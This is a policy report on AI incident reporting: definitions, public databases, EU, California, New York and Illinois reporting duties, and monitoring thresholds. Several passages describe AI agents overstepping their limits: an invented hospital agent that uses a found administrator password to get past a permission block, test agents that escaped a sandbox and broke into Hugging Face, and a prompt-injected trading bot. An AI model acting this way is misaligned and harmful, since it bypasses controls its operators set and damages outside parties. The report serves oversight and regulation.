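# Designing AI incident reporting systems: what to report, through which channel, and when to require it by law

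## What an incident reporting system does

An AI incident reporting system collects accounts of events in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm, and passes them to someone who can act on them. The reporter may be a company, one of its employees, a customer or a bystander. The body that receives the reports may be a regulator, an agency without regulatory powers, a private group or the company that made the product. Aviation and nuclear power have had such systems for decades, but AI has much less in place. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some companies to report, and a handful of public databases collect incidents, most of which have already appeared in the news.

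Testing before release cannot replace reports from use, because developers test for failures that somebody has anticipated. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that such tests miss attacks, uses that nobody planned for, and behaviour that emerges only in deployment. Reports also let a regulator learn of dangers it had not identified in advance, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by the state's governor.

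### One event, from detection to correction

In an invented case, a software company sells hospitals an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. One hospital asks the agent to merge duplicate patient records. A permission block stops it halfway through, but the agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to finish the job. It wrongly merges the records of two women with the same name, and one woman's penicillin allergy is lost from her record. The next morning, a nurse asks her about allergies before giving an injection, learns of the allergy and withholds the injection, so nobody is hurt.

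Detection is already difficult here because the evidence is split between two parties. The nurse knows that a file was wrong. The company may have a log entry showing that the password was used, if it keeps such logs, but someone or something has to flag the entry. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even when a harm is detected, its link to AI can be missed. If the hospital attributes the lost allergy to a typing mistake, the event is recorded as a clerical error. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call the step of linking a harm to AI attribution. In their account, it is one of six filters a harm must pass through to enter a public database; the others are detection, recording,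 disclosure, capture by the database and fit with the database's scope.

Suppose the nurse suspects the software. She tells her manager and the hospital tells the vendor, but the report may well go no further. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The vendor's staff may fear losing the contract, or may think an incident that caused no harm doesn't need reporting.

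A report that does reach an agency goes through triage, where an official first sorts it by urgency, credibility and responsible body. The official has to decide whether it belongs with the health regulator, the data protection authority or the cybersecurity agency. A form that reads "two records merged in error, since corrected" looks trivial. Knowing about the password would change the official's mind, but the form doesn't mention it because the hospital never knew about it.

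Investigators then need to reconstruct what the agent did, what instructions and permissions it had, and who had approved its access. If the vendor has already deleted its logs, they can only guess. Investigations also take time and staff, which cost money. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years on administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

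Corrective action can fail even after a good investigation. Suppose an AI agent used a password it found in a settings file, and the vendor deletes the password and closes the case. The agent still tends to use any credentials it finds, and other companies' products built on the same model probably do too. Those companies will learn of the problem only if the body that received the report shares the finding.

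### Hazards, near misses and harm events

That readiness was a hazard, which is a condition or flaw that could lead to an incident but has not yet led to one. A tester could have found it before the hospital bought the product.

A near miss, such as the nurse's discovery, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In a real case from August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. A harm event is one that does cause harm. In December 2025, for example, the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its vehicles struck two pedestrians. Both cases come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists recent additions to the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative.

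AI incidents include near misses and harm events, but not hazards, because with a hazard nothing has happened yet. Wei and Heim draw the same line but add a stage, the "situation", for a hazard that has met an environment where it could do damage, such as a dangerous capability in a model already open to the public. A user or a nurse may notice an incident from its effects. Someone has to look for a hazard, usually by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), so a scheme that takes reports only from users will receive few reports of hazards.

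Other organisations define "incident" differently, which makes counts hard to compare. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" in its definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs its own AI incident monitor, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly have done so. The Zoox case would be a hazard under the OECD's definition.

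Incidents also differ in what they damage. In a safety incident, an AI system harms, or could harm, people, property or the environment outside it, as the robotaxi in Zhuzhou did. In a rights incident, the system violates someone's legal, civil or human rights. Atherton lists a Florida man whom police reportedly arrested after a false facial recognition match. In a security incident, an outsider exploits a weakness in the system itself. For example, in May 2026 someone on the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

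The three need different handling. Publishing the details of a security flaw may help the next attacker, whereas other developers can learn from a safety hazard only if they hear about it. Wei and Heim add that a company can often patch a security hole, while unsafe model behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. Some events fit more than one category. The hospital case is a safety near miss, and it may also have exposed one patient's data to another patient's doctors.

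### Learning and accountability

People set up reporting systems for two purposes. One is learning, which means finding out what went wrong and changing products or procedures so that it does not happen again. The other is accountability, which means penalizing whoever is responsible for a harm or ordering them to put things right, and deterring others.

Learning from an incident and establishing who was responsible for it require the same witness. In the hospital case, the most useful witness is the engineer who gave the agent access to the settings file. She will speak more freely if her account cannot get her fired or her employer fined. But an investigator trying to establish responsibility needs her name, her employer's name and the right to use what she wrote. Each promise made to her for the sake of learning therefore makes responsibility harder to establish.

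The same conflict affects the rest of the design. Learning schemes benefit from many reports of minor events, especially near misses, while accountability schemes concentrate on serious harm, where there is a victim and something to answer for. Agencies that cannot punish usually run the learning schemes, because people who file reports trust them more. In US aviation, for example, confidential reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Regulators usually run the accountability schemes, and they may be reluctant to invite reports that would make their own supervision look poor.

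Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both learning and accountability. They review 28 reporting systems in seven industries and class 15 as learning systems and 13 as accountability systems. Aviation has both kinds, and they suggest roughly the same for AI, with several systems that each serve one purpose. They concede that one system may sometimes serve both, and a fine can also teach a company something. But a voluntary system will probably receive few reports if it sends them straight to an agency that can fine the reporter.

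### Seven design choices

Purpose is the first of seven dimensions along which Wei and Heim describe any reporting system.

| Dimension | Options | Where it is taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Above |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Choosing the reporting channel |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Above, and under the legal definitions |
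| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Setting a lower threshold for monitoring |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Choosing between a voluntary scheme and a legal duty |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Protecting those who report |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Only where it bears on the other six |

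Proposals for AI reporting often leave several of these choices open. Wei and Heim coded 30 academic and policy articles on the subject and found that only three addressed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not mention anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory.

One gap in the framework is that neither the contents of a report nor its deadline is a separate dimension. Bommasani and colleagues do include contents in their shorter list of what a system must specify: which events to report, what information to give about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The section "What a report contains and when it is due" therefore covers contents and deadlines separately.

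### Two kinds of threshold

Every scheme needs a test for which events to include. A statutory threshold is the legal test for whether a company must report an event. A monitoring threshold is a lower test that a scheme's operators set to learn from events that companies are not legally required to report.

The hospital case would probably fall below the statutory thresholds now in force, which mostly require death, injury or other serious harm. But if the nurse had not asked her question, the same flaw in the same agent might have caused a death and created a legal duty to report. A monitoring threshold based on the agent's behaviour rather than the outcome can remove this element of luck. For example, it could cover any case in which an agent uses credentials that nobody gave it.

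Legislators still have reasons to set a higher threshold. A company that misses a statutory report may face a penalty, so it has to be able to recognise the trigger, and a death is easier to recognise than a near miss. A higher threshold also keeps the number of reports down. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that covered all of them would multiply the paperwork many times over, for both the reporters and the agency. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among the rest. But starting there leaves out most of the events one could learn from, unless a second, lower threshold covers them.

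### What public databases collect, and what they miss

Most of what outsiders currently know about AI incidents comes from three public collections. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit mainly news articles, along with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors then sort these into incidents, whose numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The database depends on a small group of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically classifies clusters of news articles as incidents, hazards or neither, using language models. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) also takes submissions from the public, and its definition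 of an incident requires that the event "becomes public".

None of these totals measures how often AI causes harm. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count a story that resurfaces a month later as a second incident. Editors' interests also affect the totals. Atherton explains that the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo largely because he had gone back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur.

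California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision, so the AI Incident Database can be checked against mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and allowing for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. Some of the gap is to be expected, because minor collisions such as a scraped bumper rarely make the news. Still, journalists take a keen interest in self-driving cars and the accidents happen on public streets, so coverage of less visible AI failures is unlikely to be better.

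Some incidents are especially likely to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, makes a similar point about technical incidents in which nobody dies.

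Events inside companies are the largest gap. They often have no outside victim, the people who know about them work for the company, and a quiet fix leaves nothing for a journalist to find. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on all three collections, therefore describes its results as a record of visible responses, not a census of private repairs. Companies seldom fill the gap themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three collections into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to filings that the companies involved had made with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents, which had already come to light some other way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that outsiders can neither analyse the causes nor hold anyone to account as long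 as the detailed records stay with developers.

Internal events sometimes become public. Entry 1828 in the AI Incident Database describes AI agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, while the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating them in October 2026. The incident is in the database because Epoch AI published a report on it. If the agents had instead tried to exploit one of Trajectory Labs' own machines, no outsider could have written such a report.

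## Which AI incidents the law requires to be reported

Companies rarely report their own incidents voluntarily, so legislators have made some reports compulsory. The laws specify who must report, what kind of event counts, how much harm it must cause and how the AI must have contributed. A company has to report an incident only if all four conditions are met.

The EU and three US states have passed such laws for AI, though not all of the provisions apply yet.

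| Provision | Who must report | What triggers a report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Applies since August 2025; the AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | Originally due in August 2026; probably without practical effect until late 2027 |
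| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, as in California | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, as in California | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is bringing it into force in stages. Two of its articles impose a duty to report, and both rely on the same definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it from Article 3(49): a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

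- someone's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption in the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition opens with a broad phrase, "incident or malfunction". Under draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, this can mean a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Most AI products do some of these things regularly, so the definition's list of outcomes is what keeps the number of reports down.

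The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that passes through a human decision. If a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan and the patient dies untreated, the system has indirectly led to the death. But the harm must have occurred. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition leaves out near misses, such as the nurse's discovery in the hospital example.

An incident can be reportable without physical harm. The third outcome concerns legal obligations, and its wording omits the word "serious". The fourth covers property. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. For example, it is unclear how much property damage counts as serious, or whether breaking into a computer system counts as property damage.

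### High-risk systems and the postponed duty

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. The legal category "high-risk" covers AI in certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in products such as medical devices that already need a safety assessment. An agent that merges duplicate patient records might not qualify, since it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone.

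These providers are to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice of 26 September, gave August 2026 as the starting date and invited comments on the draft guidance until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have issued the final guidance.

The starting date has probably been delayed too. On 7 May 2026 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal called the Digital Omnibus, which, TechStory reports, delayed several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028 but did not change the rules for general-purpose models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), one related duty, a fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out under Article 27, now applies from 2 December 2027. It is less certain whether the deal also moved the date of Article 73 itself. But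 Article 73 covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk, so it can have little practical effect until the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

### General-purpose models

Article 55, the EU provision that matters now, covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, quotes the article as requiring providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

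The definition does not fit this duty well, because it refers to an AI *system*, a finished product, whereas Article 55 regulates the *model* inside it. A provider may sell access to one model to thousands of companies that build their own products on it. If one of those products hurts someone, the model has arguably contributed to a serious incident, but the provider may never hear of it.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet their obligations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Signing is one way to show compliance, but a company that does not sign still has the duty in Article 55 and must show compliance by other means. The timing also varies by model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to check which of their models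 benefit from the transition for those already on the market before 2 August 2025.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to far fewer companies (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers must report incidents. The law defines them as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU figure. Some of the law's other duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, but smaller ones must also report incidents.

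The company that sold the hospital its agent would therefore not have to report the incident to California, even if the agent had caused a death. The developer of the underlying model might have to report it, but only once it discovered what had happened. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Event | Harm that must follow |
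|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm, apparently on the scale that defines a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

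The first kind concerns weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the strongest model in the country, the developer would have to report the theft to Cal OES under this heading only if it led to someone's injury or death.

The second kind depends on how the statute defines a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to damage on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident, by doing one of three things. The model could give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.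 Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes some risks, such as those from information that people could readily find elsewhere.

The third kind requires only one injured person, but the injury must result from "loss of control", which the statute does not define.

Only the fourth kind can cover an event in which nobody has come to harm. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so an agent that deceives a customer or a stranger does not count. The event must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", because developers test whether their models will deceive them and would otherwise have to report every test in which one did. The event must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

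SB 53 has no general exemption for research or testing. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators evidently expected some incidents to occur before release.

The requirement of actual harm was partly a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from just before the bill passed, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Others removed models below the computing threshold from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

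Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions affect which companies must report incidents. The review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident", so it is left to the legislature to decide whether to change which events companies must report.

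### New York, Illinois and China

New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues record that the final version replaced this test with California's definition. Illinois did the same in SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws give developers less time to report incidents than California does, and both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta add that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment.

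Because New York and Illinois copied California's definition, developers don't have to apply three different tests to the same event. But the two states also copied the definition's gaps, so an event that California officials consider too minor to report will probably be too minor in New York and Illinois as well.

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Unlawful content or conduct triggers this duty, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The rules therefore cover many events that California's law does not, such as a chatbot producing banned political text, but they do not obviously cover a model that escapes from a test without producing illegal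 content.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. No human seems to have told them to do so, according to *When Reporting an AI Security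 Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intruders without outside help, and OpenAI did not link the attack to its test until days later. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own.

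At a hearing of California legislators on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out:

- *Model weights.* Even if the agents had taken the weights of a frontier model, nobody died or was hurt as a result.
- *Catastrophic risk.* The agents' conduct matches the statute's list twice over, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
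- *Loss of control.* OpenAI arguably did lose control of its models, but again without death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena examine condition by condition. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts in July did not make clear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing, and an agent that openly uses every available route may not be deceiving anyone. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute is meant to address.

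This last point is more debatable than Snow's statement suggests. The fourth kind of incident must demonstrate increased risk, and the statute lists evading a developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. Agents that leave a closed environment and attack an outside company on their own initiative are at least some evidence that such evasion has become more likely. If Cal OES had also found deception, it could have defended the opposite conclusion. A developer deciding whether to file would have found good arguments on both sides, and the statute does not require it to report when in doubt.

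The fourth test is also circular. Someone has to investigate to find out whether a model was deceiving its developer, but the state has nothing to investigate until it receives a report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies establish the facts before they report, although the report is meant to bring those facts out.

There have been other breaches. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared threshold.

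### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. Commentators disagree about whether it had to.

Fischer and Presta think the EU definition arguably does not cover the breach, because none of the four outcomes occurred. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required the report. But Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that the breach was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

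Two of the four outcomes did not occur. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, so there was no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A duty to report would therefore have to rest on one of the other two. The intrusion might count as serious harm to property, if "property" includes computer systems and the cost of securing them again. It might also count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which would be easiest to show if the agents had exposed personal data. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose such data.

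The Commission's guidance supports the argument more strongly than the definition does. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the statement is not binding, and a court could decide that it adds a fifth outcome to the definition's list of four.

The doubters have the better case on the wording alone. Even on the broader reading, the duty to report would depend on the agents having attacked someone. If they had escaped the sandbox and moved around the internet without attacking anyone, there would have been no prospect of any of the four outcomes, although the containment failure would have been just as serious.

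Whether the Act applies to such tests at all is also disputed. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service, but not testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). An agent that attacks a real company is plainly acting in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not decided to test it there and had tried to prevent it from getting there. Lawyers quoted in the press have argued that the exemption covers such incidents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases, so companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are exempt.

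The EU and California therefore exclude events like this one for nearly opposite reasons. California's SB 53 covers incidents inside the developer's own laboratory, but three of its four categories require harm, and two of those three require death or bodily injury. The EU's rules cover some kinds of harm that involve no injury, but they might not apply inside the laboratory.

Given these doubts, OpenAI seems to have reported out of caution. It had signed the Code of Practice, the Commission's guidance pointed towards reporting, and the breach was already public. An unnecessary report carried little risk because, according to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Failing to file a required one could lead to a fine.

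### What the AI Office did next

Commission officials told Reuters that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office could only request answers at that point, because its power to compel them began on 2 August.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

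The inquiry into the hacks themselves became public in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and requested more, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on a Euronews report. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

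Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

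Formal proceedings may not settle the dispute over reporting. Stanciuc notes that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It would still have to address the research exemption, but it would not need to decide whether a hack without casualties is a serious incident, so other developers would still not know whether such a hack counts as one.

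### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of narrow definitions can argue that a broad one would create more paperwork, especially for Cal OES, which SB 53 requires to review every report developers submit. In an August 2025 letter about Californian regulation, OpenAI (2025) made a broader version of this argument, asking readers to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if the state had burdened its aerospace industry with rules that slowed innovation.

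The argument is weaker against a simple duty to report than against heavier rules. California requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies. After the breach, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A second argument is that an emergency agency should concentrate on emergencies. SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, and Cal OES has no obvious response to an escape that is already over and has hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena reply that officials hardly need a special report to learn about mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. They think a report is most useful when the government learns something new from it, such as that models can now break out of a developer's test environment. The record of 2026 supports them. According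 to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked firms and government evaluators.

The best argument for a narrow definition is that a death or an injury is easier to recognise than a "loss of control". A developer might reasonably wonder whether it has lost control whenever an agent ignores an instruction. If a loss of control counts only when someone is injured, both the company and the regulator can tell which incidents qualify.

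But the need for clear rules does not justify every restriction in SB 53. Theft of a model's weights is fairly easy to identify whether or not anyone is hurt, so requiring an injury excludes serious cases without making the rule much clearer. The deception category requires no injury, but it is unclear because it depends on judgments about a model's conduct and future risk that even specialists dispute.

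Newsom responded to the incidents in September by ordering California agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A governor's order cannot change a statute, so the four categories will stay the same until the legislature amends them.

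## Setting a lower threshold for monitoring

A monitoring threshold is easier to change than the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, because no legislature has to act. An agency, an industry group or a single company can write one and revise it a few months later if it brings in too many or too few reports. Mistakes also have milder consequences, because a company that misreads a monitoring rule usually faces no fine.

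A good monitoring rule relies mostly on facts that the person applying it can see. That person will often be an engineer reading a log the morning after something odd happened. She can see what the agent did and which limits it was under, but she may not know whether anyone got hurt, and she may never find out why the agent did it.

### Five kinds of trigger

The sample rules below are illustrations, and a real scheme would have to adjust the numbers.

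| Trigger | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Actual harm | Report any event in which an AI system's action led to an injury that needed treatment, or to a loss above $10,000. |
| Plausible harm | Report any event that would probably have injured someone if one more safeguard had failed. |
| Listed behaviour | Report any case in which an agent uses credentials nobody gave it, switches off its own logging, copies model weights or poses as a human. |
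| Breached control or permission | Report any action that takes an agent past a technical limit or outside its assigned task. |
| Count or rate | Report when 20 events with the same cause occur within 30 days, or when the weekly rate of one kind of harm rises a quarter above its six-month average. |

The rule on actual harm covers moderate damage that the statutes do not. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and does documented psychological harm, but stays below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The rule does not cover near misses or harm that the company never hears about. A vendor can exploit the second gap by not asking its customers what happened afterwards, and if a customer tells it anyway, it can blame human error.

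A rule on plausible harm would have covered the nurse's discovery in the hospital case, since her question was the last safeguard before the injection. But the engineer applying the rule has to imagine what would have happened if something else had failed, and she will miss any danger that doesn't occur to her. A company that would rather not report can nearly always name another check that would have caught the problem, such as a question from the pharmacist or the old paper file still in the cabinet.

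With a list of behaviours, she doesn't have to guess. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's health regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The hospital agent's use of a password it had found would be reportable in the same way. But a list omits whatever its writers did not think of. Few people drawing one up in early 2026 would have included "files a visa application", for example. Companies can also read the items narrowly, for instance by arguing that an agent has been given any password in a file it may open.

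The rule on breached controls catches behaviour that nobody had listed, because it applies however the agent got past the limit. It misses harm within the limits, since a chatbot may encourage a user's delusions without exceeding its permissions. It also gives vendors a reason to set loose limits. An agent with an administrator's rights from the start will never exceed them, so the most careless company may file the fewest reports. A scheme can reduce this problem by prescribing minimum limits that every operator must set.

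Counts and rates are meant to detect harm that builds up from many small events. According to Gomez and colleagues, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. They also cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A count would catch the Grok images, and a rate could catch an increase in risk factors among ChatGPT users. But a rate would miss a level that is high and steady, and neither rule would catch a single grave event. To avoid reporting, a company could measure its "normal" level during a bad period, or split one cause into several categories so that none reaches 20.

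These rules fail in different cases, so a scheme should combine them. A list and a rule on breached controls cover most single events, and a count covers events that accumulate. Actual harm matters less here because the statutes already cover the most serious harm.

### The federal definition of a control incident

The US government's guidance focuses on breached controls. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) links the practices to the summer's sandbox escapes, which by then included one at Meta. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term.

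The central term in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the "SI control incident". One occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" their operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The event counts even if it affects no outsider. In the hospital case, the agent caused a control incident when it used the administrator's password, before it had wrongly merged any records.

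The word "implicit" is useful because operators do not write down every limit. The vendor never told its agent to leave passwords alone, but the permission block implied that it should. The agencies also advise operators to give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and limits, which makes it easier to tell afterwards whether an agent overstepped them.

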